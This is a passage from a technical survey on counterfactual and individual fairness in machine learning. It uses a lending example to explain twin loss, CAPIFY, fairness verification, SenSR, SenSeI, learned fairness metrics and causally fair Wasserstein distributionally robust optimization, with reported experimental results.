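| U | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| U + 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
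| 1 for everyone | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The replacement argument turned X into U, which is fair but not the best fair predictor. Using group 1 as the reference would give U + 2, which also has a loss of 3. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the best fair predictor under squared error is the average of the optimal predictions for the person and for all the counterfactual versions. Here those predictions are U and U + 2, which average to U + 1. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that weights each prediction by the probability of the corresponding attribute value, which matters when the groups differ in size.

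Requiring fairness raises the lender's ordinary loss from 1 to 2. According to Yang and colleagues, such a requirement does not raise this loss when the outcome has the same distribution for every member of a set. This condition holds for the car insurer, because a driver and the driver's twin have the same accident rate, but not for the lender, because an applicant and the applicant's twin differ by two units in expected repayment.

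### Penalizing the loss or penalizing the difference

A lender could also add a penalty to the ordinary loss when predictions differ between a person and their twins, as Garg and colleagues did for toxic comment classification. Yang and colleagues compare several such penalties, some based on how much the loss rises from the original record to the one with the highest loss, and others on how far apart the predictions are. A zero rise in loss for one person does not imply equal predictions. If an applicant repays 1 and the model predicts 3 for the applicant and 1 for the twin, the predictions differ, but the loss does not rise because it is lower for the twin.

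The two approaches also differ in how strongly they discourage small amounts of unfairness. Suppose a predictor lies a fraction s of the way from U + 1 to X, so that twins' predictions differ by 2s. Its ordinary loss is 1 + (1 − s)², and its twin loss is about 2 + 2.33s + s². Near s = 0, the twin loss rises roughly in proportion to s, and its minimum is at s = 0. If the lender instead adds λ times the squared difference between twins' predictions to the ordinary loss, the minimum is at s = 1/(1 + 4λ), which is positive for every finite λ. With λ = 1, twins' predictions still differ by 0.4.

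The loss function also matters. The hinge loss, which many classifiers use, is zero for any prediction that is correct by a wide enough margin. If a person is certain to repay, scores of 2 for the person and 3 for the twin both have zero loss, so an unfair predictor can have the same worst-case loss as a fair one. Squared error with noisy outcomes rules out such ties.

### Why the label has to stay fixed

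Suppose the adversary recomputes every descendant of A, including the outcome. An applicant from group 0 then has a twin who scores two points higher and repays two units more. Predicting X misses by e on both records, so its worst-case loss is 1, the same as its ordinary loss. No predictor can do better, since e is unpredictable, so minimizing this loss gives the lender no reason to choose a fair predictor. The fair predictor U + 1 has a higher worst-case loss. It misses by 1 − e on one record and by −1 − e on the other, and the larger of the two squared errors is (1 + |e|)², which averages about 3.60.

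The equivalence between twin loss and counterfactual fairness therefore depends on keeping the label fixed across a person's twins. Ehyaei and colleagues do this in their Wasserstein formulation by giving any change to the label an infinite transport cost.

In the lending model, the rule is hard to interpret as a precaution against anything that could happen. Under the causal model, the applicant's twin would repay more, yet the twin loss penalizes the lender for predicting that. The loss reflects a judgment that the prediction should suit the actual person whichever group the record shows, rather than an estimate of how well the lender would do if applicants belonged to another group. The lender needs a moral or legal reason for that judgment. This difficulty does not arise where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, as with the car insurer, because keeping the label and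 recomputing it give the same result.

### When the model cannot use the protected attribute

The predictor U + 1 equals X − 2A + 1, so it needs A as an input. Suppose the lender may use only predictors of the form c + bX. Replacing such a predictor with its value at the group 0 twin gives c + b(X − 2A), which does not have that form unless b is zero, so the proof no longer applies.

In this class, the best choice against the adversary is to predict 1 for everyone, with a loss of 3. Relying on the score a little would improve ordinary accuracy but increase the lender's loss on the twins. Predicting 1 for everyone is fair, but it cannot distinguish between applicants, and its loss is higher than the 2 that the lender could achieve by using A.

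The best worst-case predictor in such a class may not even be fair. If belonging to group 1 adds one point to the score instead of two, the constant predictor becomes 0.5 and has a twin loss of 2.25. The predictor 0.25 + 0.5X has a twin loss of about 2.05, so the lender prefers it, although its predictions for twins differ by 0.5. When the attribute has a small effect on a useful feature, using the feature can reduce the loss by more than the adversary can increase it through that feature. With access to A, the lender could predict U + 0.5, which is fair and has a loss of 1.25.

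### Adding small changes to the twins

Research on adversarial attacks usually concerns small changes to ordinary features, such as a slightly different income. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023), which predates the paper on Wasserstein balls, combines these changes with counterfactual twins.

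They first translate each record into what they call the semi-latent space, which keeps the recorded value of the protected attribute and replaces every other feature with its background term. The lender's record (A, X) becomes (A, U). A person and a twin differ only in A in this space, so changing A and translating back gives the twin. They keep the recorded value of A because A may have causes of its own, which an intervention overrides.

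Ehyaei and colleagues then define a fair metric on this space that gives zero distance to any change in the protected attribute. For the lender it is

d((a, x), (a′, x′)) = |(x − 2a) − (x′ − 2a′)|,

the difference between two people's values of U. The causal adversarial perturbation set of a person contains every record within distance Δ of that person. If Δ is small enough and only the protected attribute has distinct values at zero distance, the set consists of the person and the twins, each surrounded by small changes to the continuous features. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1, a radius of 0.05 allows scores from 0.95 to 1.05 in group 0 and from 2.95 to 3.05 in group 1. At a radius of zero, only the applicant and the twin remain.

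A classifier satisfies CAPI fairness (individual fairness based on causal adversarial perturbations) if the distance between its outputs for any two records is at most the distance between the records under this metric. This is Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition with a metric from a causal model. It implies counterfactual fairness because twins are at distance zero, and it also limits how much small changes can alter the output. Counterfactual fairness does not imply CAPI fairness; for example, if the protected attribute affects nothing, a classifier that ignores it is counterfactually fair, but a tiny change in another feature can still reverse a decision near the threshold.

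For the same reason, a yes-or-no classifier with continuous features can't satisfy CAPI fairness everywhere unless it gives everyone the same decision. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore measure the unfair area, the set of people whose decision would change somewhere within their perturbation set. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 1. At radius zero, the unfair area contains the 68% of applicants with U between −1 and 1, because their group 0 versions fall short of the threshold and their group 1 versions reach it. A radius of 0.05 raises the share to 71%. If the lender instead approves everyone with U of at least 0, the unfair area is empty at radius zero and contains only the 4% of applicants closest to the threshold at radius 0.05.

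A lender can also repair an existing classifier by approving every rejected applicant whose twin would be approved. Each applicant then gets the same decision as their twin, because the twin of a twin is the original person. In the example, the lender newly approves group 0 applicants with scores between −1 and 1, about a third of all applicants. The threshold becomes U = −1 in both groups, and the classifier is counterfactually fair. Small changes can still reverse the decision for people near the new threshold.

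### Training with CAPIFY

To deal with both problems during training, Ehyaei and colleagues start from the largest loss over the perturbation set and derive an upper bound that is easier to compute. Their method, CAPIFY, minimizes the average of

ordinary loss + μ₁ × (largest loss over the twins) + μ₂ × γ + μ₃ × (size of the gradient).

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the continuous features change, and γ is the largest error within radius Δ of a linear approximation of the loss in those features. These two terms discourage sharp changes in the loss near each person. The weights μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ were all 1 in the experiments.

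The equivalence result concerns the twin loss alone, but CAPIFY adds the ordinary loss, which favors the unfair predictor. In the lending model with squared error and without the two smoothness terms, U + 1 minimizes the sum only if the twin loss's weight, μ₁, is at least about 0.86. With a smaller weight, the predictor that minimizes the sum treats twins differently.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, Adult (income) and COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute and causal graphs from Nabi and Shpitser. They also used a partly synthetic loan dataset and three synthetic ones. The table compares ordinary training, direct training against the worst record in the perturbation set, and CAPIFY. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of people in the unfair area at radius zero, both in percent and averaged over 100 random seeds.

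| Data | Ordinary training | Direct worst-case training | CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80, 18 | 80, 18 | 78, 3 |
| COMPAS | 68, 17 | 67, 10 | 63, 1 |
| Loan | 85, 35 | 67, 26 | 70, 22 |
| Synthetic, attribute affects no feature | 72, 2 | 59, 34 | 72, 0 |
| Synthetic, linear | 68, 43 | 59, 90 | 62, 15 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 71, 54 | 34, 46 | 45, 36 |

On the real data, CAPIFY nearly eliminated the unfair area but lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points. On the loan data, it lowered accuracy by 15 points and still left 22% of people in the unfair area. Both the training and these measurements assume that the causal model is correct.

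Direct worst-case training, the method closest to the theory, put 90% of people in the unfair area on the linear data, about twice as many as ordinary training. The classifier there was a logistic regression, which can represent the fair replacement h̃, so a true minimizer would have had no unfair area at radius zero. This suggests that the failure came from the training procedure, which made only ten passes over the data, rather than from the objective. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of direct worst-case training to known problems with adversarial training. They also concede that CAPIFY has no theoretical guarantee of producing an individually fair classifier.

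### Guarantees for every person

The twin loss is still an average over people. Suppose the lender predicts X for applicants with U above 3, about one in 740, and U + 1 for everyone else. The twin loss rises only from 2 to 2.0045, yet each of those applicants gets a prediction that differs by 2 from their twin's. A training set of a few hundred records might not include any such applicant.

Verification methods try to prove that no such person exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the aim as showing that a specified domain contains no pair of inputs that violates the requirement. A search that fails to find such a pair is much weaker evidence that none exists.

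*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) treats the question as an optimization problem, minimizing f(x) − f(x′) over all pairs of valid records x and x′ whose features differ by no more than a set amount. The model is fair if the minimum is no lower than −δ, where δ is the tolerated difference. If a solver proves a lower bound of −δ or more, the lender has a certificate that covers everyone, including people who appear in no dataset. A verifier is sound if its certificates are always correct, and complete if it always finishes with either a certificate or a real violation.

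For linear models the method is both sound and complete, although it can take exponential time. For classifiers with polynomial or Gaussian kernels, which are curved rather than linear, John and colleagues guarantee only soundness. They show that the problem is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree two, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient method that always works.

John and colleagues used a verifier to certify models under the attribute-flip test. On the Adult data, with race as the protected attribute, the verifier found a violation in a linear model in 47 seconds. The model's predicted income for a 60-year-old married professional fell below $50,000 when his race was changed from White to Other. A second linear model, trained with race set to the same value for everyone, received a certificate and had the same test accuracy of 82.1%. Training with a constant race value did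 not work for a Gaussian-kernel model, because it compares each new record with stored training records, and a new value of race still changes that comparison.

On German credit data, random testing with 50,000 samples found no violation in any of six models, but the verifier produced actual violations in two of them.

A certificate for the flip test does not establish anything about twins, but John and colleagues note that users can add linear constraints without changing the type of problem. The lender could therefore let X vary and require x′ − 2a′ = x − 2a, which restricts the search to pairs of twins. For a linear predictor, the solver would then check whether tA + 2tX is zero.

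Neural networks are harder because their outputs are complicated curves. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) encloses each curved part between straight-line segments. This turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Solving it gives an upper bound on how far the outputs can differ for any two people within distance ε under a fair metric. The bound is valid even if the solver stops early, though it may be loose.

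Methods that check a network's robustness around one given input do not apply here because both people in the pair can be anywhere in the input space. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) makes the same distinction for inputs that differ only in protected attributes. Benussi and colleagues learned their metrics from data, but one form they use, the Mahalanobis distance, can also express the lender's |U − U′|. At ε = 0, the certificate would then guarantee counterfactual fairness.

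Benussi and colleagues certified networks trained without the protected attribute. In each of them, the predicted probabilities for two people at a distance of 0.25 could differ by more than 0.5, enough to put them in different classes. They then trained networks using a solver that found, for each training point, the similar person whose prediction differed most, and they penalized that difference. For networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified difference was on average about 79,000 times smaller than for networks trained without the attribute, and about 28,000 times smaller than for SenSR, which looks for the worst case by following gradients and may miss it. Balanced accuracy improved slightly. Training took about three hours on average, for networks with at most two hidden layers of 64 units.

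Attempts to certify networks that were not trained to be fair have mostly found violations. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, divide the possible inputs into regions, remove the parts of the network that are inactive in each region, and give the smaller problem to a logic solver. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers, could not decide the other 6, and certified none. They propose starting from a network that is easy to certify because it is not yet accurate, then allowing only updates that provably preserve fairness.

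Their definition is again the attribute-flip test. Counterfactual fairness can be guaranteed by construction. If a lender trains any model h and then reports h̃, or the average of h over each applicant's twins, each applicant gets the same prediction as their twins, including applicants with U above 3. This guarantee needs no solver, but it holds only if the lender has computed the twins correctly.

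## Wasserstein robustness with a fairness metric

Averaging a model's predictions over each applicant's twins requires a causal model. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) proposes SenSR, a method that requires less. It starts from a list of directions in which two people's records may differ without the difference counting, then trains a model against an adversary that can move records along those directions without penalty.

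### Free directions and the auditor's problem

Write each person's features, including the protected attribute, as a vector x. The chosen directions span the sensitive subspace. The fair metric ignores the part of the difference between two people that lies in this subspace and measures the rest:

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ(I − P)(x − x′),

where P is the projection onto the subspace. Turning (x, y) into (x′, y′) costs d(x, x′)² if the labels are equal. If they differ, the cost is infinite, so the adversary can never change an outcome.

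Yurochkin and colleagues describe the adversary as an auditor, like the researchers who swap names on résumés. The auditor collects records with distribution P̂ and looks for the altered distribution on which the model h does worst:

maximize E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)] over all Q within Wasserstein distance δ of P̂.

The radius δ limits how far the auditor can move records. A model is distributionally robustly fair at level τ if this maximum is at most τ. Like the twin loss, this definition compares predictions with the recorded labels, so a model can fail the audit for inaccuracy even if it treats everyone alike.

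### From distributions to individual records

The auditor has infinitely many distributions to search. A duality formula from Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, replaces this search with a separate search around each record and a choice of one number, λ:

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + average over i of max over x of [ℓ(h(x), yᵢ) − λd(x, xᵢ)²] }.

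λ is the penalty per unit of transport cost, and the auditor moves each record to wherever the loss minus the penalty for moving it is largest.

It is easy to prove that the right side of the formula is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every λ ≥ 0. Under any plan whose average cost is at most δ, the loss at a record's destination equals the loss minus λ times the cost of moving the record, plus λ times that cost. The first part is at most the inner maximum, and the second averages at most λδ. It is harder to prove that the best λ gives the worst-case loss exactly.

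Blanchet and Murthy assume that the transport cost is zero only when a record stays in place. SenSR's cost violates this assumption, but the upper bound does not need it. Yurochkin and Sun (2020) later proved a similar formula in *SenSeI*. Their proof uses the fact that leaving every record in place has zero cost, which is below any positive budget, and this remains true when some moves also have zero cost. The next section discusses further questions about duality that arise when the cost is built from a causal model.

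In the lending model, suppose the free direction in the coordinates (A, X) is (1, 2), the step from an applicant to the twin. Then d² = (U − U′)²/5, where 5 is the squared length of (1, 2). If the predictor U + 1 has error r on an applicant's repayment, the inner maximum under squared error is r²λ/(λ − 5) for λ above 5 and infinite otherwise. The average of r² is 2, so with δ = 0.004 we minimize 0.004λ + 2λ/(λ − 5). The minimum is at λ = 55, where the two terms are 0.22 and 2.2, so the worst-case loss is 2.42, compared with an ordinary loss of 2.

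The extra 0.42 comes from small changes in U, not from changes in group membership. Guarding against these small changes pulls predictions toward the average, and once δ reaches 1/15, the best linear predictor predicts 1 for everyone. The radius therefore controls protection against ordinary changes, while the free directions determine the fairness requirement, which applies even at radius zero.

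### The training algorithm

SenSR trains a model by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a batch of training records.
2. For each record, search for the altered features x* that maximize ℓ(h(x*), y) − λd(x*, x)². The search follows the gradient, first along the free directions only and then, if δ is positive, in all directions.
3. Update the price to max(0, λ − α(δ − average of d(x*, x)²)), where α is a step size. The price rises if the moves exceeded the budget and falls if they did not use it up.
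4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce its loss on the altered records, using the original labels.

Steps 2 and 4 are standard adversarial training with a different measure of distance.

### What each direction enforces

The same algorithm can enforce either the attribute-flip test or counterfactual fairness, depending on which direction of movement has zero transport cost. The table gives the transport cost of moving the applicant with A = 0 and X = 1 to the flipped record and to the twin. It also gives the best linear predictor at radius zero.

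| Free directions in (A, X) | Cost to flipped record (1, 1) | Cost to twin (1, 3) | Best linear predictor | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | X | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0 | X − 2A + 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 for everyone | 3 |

SenSR's search treats A as a continuous number, so the adversary can move a record anywhere along the line through (0, 1) in the free direction. If it can move the record without limit, a linear predictor has finite worst-case loss only if it is constant along that line. This requires tA = 0 for the direction (1, 0), which is the condition for passing the flip test, and tA + 2tX = 0 for (1, 2), which is counterfactual fairness. A lender who accepts 0.5 of the 2 points that A adds to the score, as in the path-specific example, would choose (1, 1.5).

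### How SenSR learns its directions

Yurochkin and colleagues either let an expert supply the directions that the metric ignores or learn them from data. If the data record the protected attribute for at least some people, they fit a logistic regression that predicts it from the other features and use the direction of the coefficients. For the Adult income data, they use three directions: the gender entry, the race entry, and the coefficients of a regression that predicts gender.

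This recipe finds features that help predict the attribute, even if the attribute does not affect them. Suppose the lender also records savings S = U + noise, where the noise is standard normal and independent of everything else. Group membership does not affect savings, so the twin differs from the applicant only in A and X. But a regression that predicts A from X and S has coefficients of 4 on X and −2 on S. Savings improve the prediction because they indicate how much of a high score comes from U and how much from the group.

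The free direction in (X, S) is therefore (2, −1), but the step from an applicant to the twin is (2, 0). If the lender also frees the A entry, the predictor X + 2S is constant along every free direction and passes the audit at radius zero, yet its predictions for an applicant and the twin still differ by 2. Without savings, the recipe would free both A and X, leaving only constant predictors.

If nobody has recorded the protected attribute, Yurochkin and colleagues start from groups of comparable records and assign zero distance to the directions in which members of a group differ most. For text, a group might be a list of first names. The result depends on who chooses the groups. Pairing records such as (0, 1) and (1, 3) would give the lender the direction (1, 2), while pairing records such as (0, 1) and (1, 1) would give (1, 0). Choosing the first kind of pair requires the same causal knowledge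 as computing twins.

The metric also treats the remaining features as if each could change alone. Ehyaei and colleagues object that it therefore measures similarity incorrectly when one feature affects another, as education affects income.

### Results on sentiment and income

In the first experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a neural network to classify words as positive or negative from their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how people use the words. They then used it to score 94 first names, which should have no sentiment. The race gap is the difference between the average scores of typically white and typically African American names, measured before conversion to probabilities. To test whether the benefit extends beyond names, they also measured the cuisine gap, the difference between the scores of "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food.

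SenSR learned 50 directions from about 11,000 baby names, only 32 of which were test names. An expert version used the test names instead.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Earlier method for debiasing embeddings | 94 | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Wasserstein DRO, ordinary distance | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
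| Deleting the sensitive directions | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, expert version | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

SenSR reduced the race gap from 7.01 to 0.30 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The metric contributed much of this reduction, since DRO with ordinary Euclidean distance (third row) left more than half of the gap. The expert version did best on the names it had used but much worse than standard SenSR on cuisine, a pattern Yurochkin and colleagues call fairness overfitting.

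The second experiment used data on 45,222 people from the Adult dataset to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. Spouse consistency is the share of people who get the same prediction whether the record lists them as a husband or a wife. Gender-race consistency is the share who get the same prediction for all four combinations of two genders and two races. The last two columns summarize differences in true positive rates between groups. Because only a quarter of people are high earners, the experiment uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners.

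| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Spouse consistency | Gender-race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9 | .848 | .865 | .179 | .089 |
| Deleting the sensitive directions | 82.7 | .868 | 1.00 | .145 | .064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5 | .807 | .841 | .082 | .070 |
| CoCL, another debiasing method | 79.0 | – | – | .163 | .080 |
| SenSR | 78.9 | .934 | .984 | .068 | .055 |

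Spouse consistency rose from .848 to .934, while balanced accuracy fell by four points. Yurochkin and colleagues count the rise as generalization, since they did not directly set the metric to ignore changes in the husband and wife entries. But these entries are strong clues to gender, so the regression that predicts gender probably gave them considerable weight. Both consistency measures are also attribute-flip tests that hold occupation and working hours fixed, so they cannot show whether SenSR made the model counterfactually fair.

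Deleting the sensitive directions before training makes predictions exactly constant along them. With a flexible enough model, it also gives the ideal solution to SenSR's problem at radius zero, by the same replacement argument as for twins. The differences between the two methods must therefore come from SenSR's positive radius, which was only 0.001 here, or from how its training reaches a solution. We cannot tell from the table which of these explains them.

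### SenSeI and differences in output

SenSR ties fairness to accuracy by measuring the loss on altered records. Yurochkin and Sun's later method, SenSeI, separates them. It minimizes

ordinary loss + ρR(h),

where R(h) is the largest average difference between the predictions for original and altered records that an adversary can produce within the budget. Labels do not enter R(h), so a constant model has R(h) = 0 however inaccurate it is.

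The duality formula and the algorithm change only slightly. Step 2 finds the altered record that maximizes the difference between its prediction and the original record's, minus λ times the distance between the two records. Step 4 reduces the loss on the original record plus ρ times the difference in predictions.

The weight ρ lets a lender choose a compromise. In an artificial example where the metric assigned zero distance to horizontal movement, SenSR produced a horizontal decision boundary even at radius zero, while SenSeI's boundary gradually became horizontal as ρ grew. In the lending model, with A restricted to 0 and 1 and the squared difference as the penalty, raising ρ from 1 to 10 at radius zero shrinks the gap between twins' predictions from 0.4 to about 0.05.

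Yurochkin and Sun compared the methods on toxic comments and on about 400,000 short biographies, from which a model predicts one of 28 occupations. Consistency is the share of texts whose classification stayed the same under every swap of 50 identity terms in the comments, or under a gender swap in the biographies. Logit pairing, the penalty of Garg and colleagues, uses random swaps instead of the worst alteration.

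| Method | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | .807 | .621 | .842 | .942 |
| SenSR | .794 | .729 | .842 | .976 |
| Logit pairing | .795 | .763 | .841 | .974 |
| SenSeI | .791 | .773 | .843 | .977 |

All three fair methods improved consistency considerably, and on the biographies they did so with almost no loss of accuracy. SenSeI's lead over logit pairing on the comments is small compared with the reported variation of 0.04 to 0.05 across ten runs. On the Adult data, SenSeI with ρ = 40 raised spouse consistency to .945 and reduced the gender gap to .043, but its balanced accuracy was only 76.8% and its gender-race consistency, .963, was below SenSR's.

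### Learning the metric from judgments

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) studies the method based on comparable groups, under the name FACE, and adds a second method, EXPLORE, for data in which people judge whether pairs are comparable. EXPLORE assumes that a judge calls two people at distance d comparable with probability 2/(1 + exp(d²)), which is 1 when d is zero. It then finds the metric that makes the observed judgments most likely. The paper recommends FACE when the groups are reliable and EXPLORE when the judgments are noisy.

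They tested both on word embeddings, using lists of names to learn the metrics. They looked at seven unwanted associations, such as African American names with unpleasant words. With each method, five of the seven were no longer statistically significant. None of the learned metrics removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered words to the comparable groups.

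On the Adult data, SenSR with an EXPLORE metric reached a spouse consistency of .966 and a balanced accuracy of 79.4%, both better than SenSR alone. Mukherjee and colleagues labeled two people comparable if they had opposite genders and were in the same income class, without having a human judge the pairs. They thereby treated recorded income as a fair standard of comparison.

This rule would not recover twins in the lending model. Applicants from different groups who repay the same amount differ by one point in score on average, while twins differ by two points and flipped records by zero. The metric would therefore reflect a third standard of fairness, which nobody explicitly chose.

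Other researchers have tried to learn the metric from people's judgments. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) explores using absolute ratings of individuals, because records of such ratings may already exist from past decisions. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether person i is more similar to j or to k. Their method allows for mistaken answers, and they prove that its estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows.

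Olson and colleagues then trained SenSeI with the estimated metric on five datasets. They measured how much the model's loss rose when they replaced each record with a comparable one on which the model did worse. The increase under the estimated metric was within 0.6% of the increase under the true metric.

The true metric in these experiments was a random matrix, and a computer simulated the answers. The experiments support the claim that the algorithm can recover a metric that exists, but they don't test whether people share a metric. They also used half of all possible questions, which for the synthetic datasets meant roughly 840,000 answers about 120 people.

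### Violations hidden by an average

SenSR's auditor averages over the population, as the twin loss does, and Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can detect only aggregate violations. Individual fairness is stricter because it applies to each person. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that the Lipschitz condition with constant L holds exactly when moving any one person by a distance of at most s, for any s, changes that person's prediction by at most Ls.

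SenSeI limits how many people the model can treat unfairly, but it does not protect any particular person. If R(h) is at most τ, then the share of people whose prediction can change by t or more within the radius is at most τ/t. The earlier lender predicts X for the one applicant in 740 with U above 3 and U + 1 for everyone else. Twins' predictions differ by 2 for those applicants, so at radius zero the average difference is 2/740. With τ = 2/740 and t = 2, the bound is 1/740, which is exactly the share of applicants with a difference of 2 or more.

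An average budget makes the audit stricter in one respect, since it lets a few records move much farther than a per-person limit would. The search also produces a specific alteration for each record, so an auditor can examine the largest changes individually instead of relying on the average.

Yurochkin and Sun chose an average because no finite sample can reveal a violation that affects a vanishingly small share of people. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives another reason, which is that enforcing the condition directly on every pair is generally computationally intractable. A lender who needs a guarantee for everyone still has to use either a verifier or a predictor that is fair by construction.

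### How errors in the metric affect the guarantee

A model can pass the audit under the wrong metric and still give twins different predictions. For example, the lender's metric might assign zero distance to moves along (1, 1.5) when a person and their twin actually differ by (1, 2). The predictor X − 1.5A then has no violation at radius zero, but its predictions for the two differ by half a point.

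Yurochkin and colleagues bound the effect of such errors. They compare the worst-case loss in the whole population under the correct metric with the worst-case loss in a sample of n people under the learned metric. With probability at least 1 − t, the two differ, for every model in the class, by at most

B = 48C/√n + 48LD²/√(nδ) + LηD²/√δ + M√(log(2/t)/(2n)).

Here C measures the complexity of the model class, D is the largest distance between two people under either metric, and M is the largest possible loss. The loss changes by at most L per unit of fair distance, and the learned transport cost is wrong by at most ηD².

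Every term except the third shrinks as the sample grows. The third arises because an error of ηD² in the transport cost can change the result by up to the multiplier λ times that error. Since λ is at most L/√δ, the change is at most LηD²/√δ. This bound grows as the radius δ shrinks, and at the radius of 0.001 used for the Adult data, 1/√δ is about 32.

More data reduce the third term only if they also improve the metric. For FACE, Mukherjee and colleagues show that if comparable pairs also differ in relevant ways, part of the bound on η remains however many pairs the lender collects. This part equals 1/(q − 1), where q is the ratio of the weakest variation along the sensitive directions to the strongest other variation within pairs. It is 0.25 when q is 5 and 0.1 when q is 11.

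The guarantee for the trained model is weaker still. Under it, an auditor can raise the model's loss by at most τ* + 2B, where τ* is the worst-case loss that some model in the class achieves. Since τ* measures loss, it can be large simply because outcomes are hard to predict. In the lending model with A restricted to 0 and 1, τ* is 2 at radius zero. If a predictor's outputs for twins differ by 0.8, the auditor can raise its loss by only about 1.73, so the guarantee would not rule out this predictor even with B = 0.

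The bound also assumes that one finite L works for every model in the class. If the fair distance along a direction is zero, every model's loss must be constant in that direction before training begins. The predictor X violates this when the distance along (1, 2) is zero. A small positive distance would allow a finite L, but L would grow as the distance shrank. Yurochkin and Sun's corresponding theorem for SenSeI avoids this assumption by using the largest possible difference between outputs, but it takes the metric as given.

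## Wasserstein robustness with a causal fairness metric

SenSR gives twins equal predictions only if someone has chosen the right free directions. A lender with a causal model can instead compute the twins, even when the equations are nonlinear and no single direction leads from every person to their twin. Ehyaei and colleagues, in their paper on Wasserstein balls and structural causal models, build the transport cost from the causal model. Their method, causally fair DRO, is the main formal link between counterfactual fairness and worst-case robustness.

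### A distance that is zero between twins

Ehyaei and colleagues start from an example with gender G, education E and income I in standardized units:

E = G + U_E,  I = G + 2E + U_I.

A man (G = 1) with education 1 and income 1 has background terms U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. His twin is a woman with education 0 and income −2. Although they share the same background terms, the differences in their education and income add up to a distance of 4. This distance also exaggerates small changes. Raising the man's U_E by 0.05 raises his education by 0.05 and his income by 0.1, which moves him a distance of 0.15. If gender, education and income did not affect each other, the distance would be 0.05.

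A causally fair dissimilarity function d avoids both problems by meeting two conditions:

1. The distance between a person and any of that person's twins is zero.
2. A small enough change in the background terms of the features other than A produces a distance as small as we like.

If d also satisfies the triangle inequality, it can depend only on these background terms, because replacing a person v with a twin v_a cannot change the distance to any other person w. The distance between v and v_a is 0, so the triangle inequality gives d(v, w) ≤ d(v_a, w), and swapping v and v_a gives the opposite inequality.

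The two conditions alone would also permit a function that assigns distance zero to every pair of people. For their theorems, Ehyaei and colleagues therefore take d to be a norm of the difference in background terms. In the lending model this is |U − U′|, the metric used in CAPI fairness. Here it serves as the transport cost between people in a Wasserstein ball, while changing an outcome still has infinite cost.

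If the protected attribute has causes of its own, the distance may have to cover records that the original causal model can never generate. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, give an example in which V₁ is −1 or 1 and the protected attribute is V₂ = V₁U₂, where U₂ is 0 or 1. Someone with V₁ = V₂ = 1 has a twin with V₁ = 1 and V₂ = −1, but no value of U₂ produces that combination. Causally fair DRO handles this by dropping the equation for the protected attribute and treating its recorded value as a free input.

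### What the ball contains at radius zero

Suppose the data contain two applicants, (A, X) = (0, 1) and (1, 2), whose twins are (1, 3) and (0, 0). Each applicant is at distance zero from their twin, so a ball of radius zero contains the observed distribution, the three others we get by swapping one or both applicants, and every distribution that splits an applicant's weight between the two versions. Swapping leaves each person's outcome unchanged. With N applicants and two groups, there are 2ᴺ ways to choose one version of each person.

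The adversary can pick whichever version of each person has the larger loss, so the worst-case loss at radius zero is the twin loss. Since a larger ball contains every smaller one, the worst-case loss at any radius is at least the twin loss.

### Duality when different people are at distance zero

Ehyaei and colleagues point out that earlier theorems about Wasserstein DRO do not directly cover such a cost. For example, one formula gives the worst-case loss as the expected loss plus δ times the steepest rate at which the loss can change. The predictor X has different losses for an applicant and the twin, who are at distance zero, so no finite rate exists. The formula therefore gives no useful answer, even though the true worst-case loss under absolute error is finite.

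The solution is to merge each person with their twins. Let u stand for the background terms that they share, and assign to u the largest loss among the versions:

ℓ̄(u, y) = max over a of ℓ(h(a, u), y),

where h(a, u) is the prediction for the version in group a. Because changing A is free, the adversary can first decide where to move u and then choose the worst group. The problem is therefore the same as an ordinary DRO problem on the background terms with loss ℓ̄. In that smaller space, different points are at a positive distance from each other, so the standard duality theorem applies.

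Translating the result back to records gives

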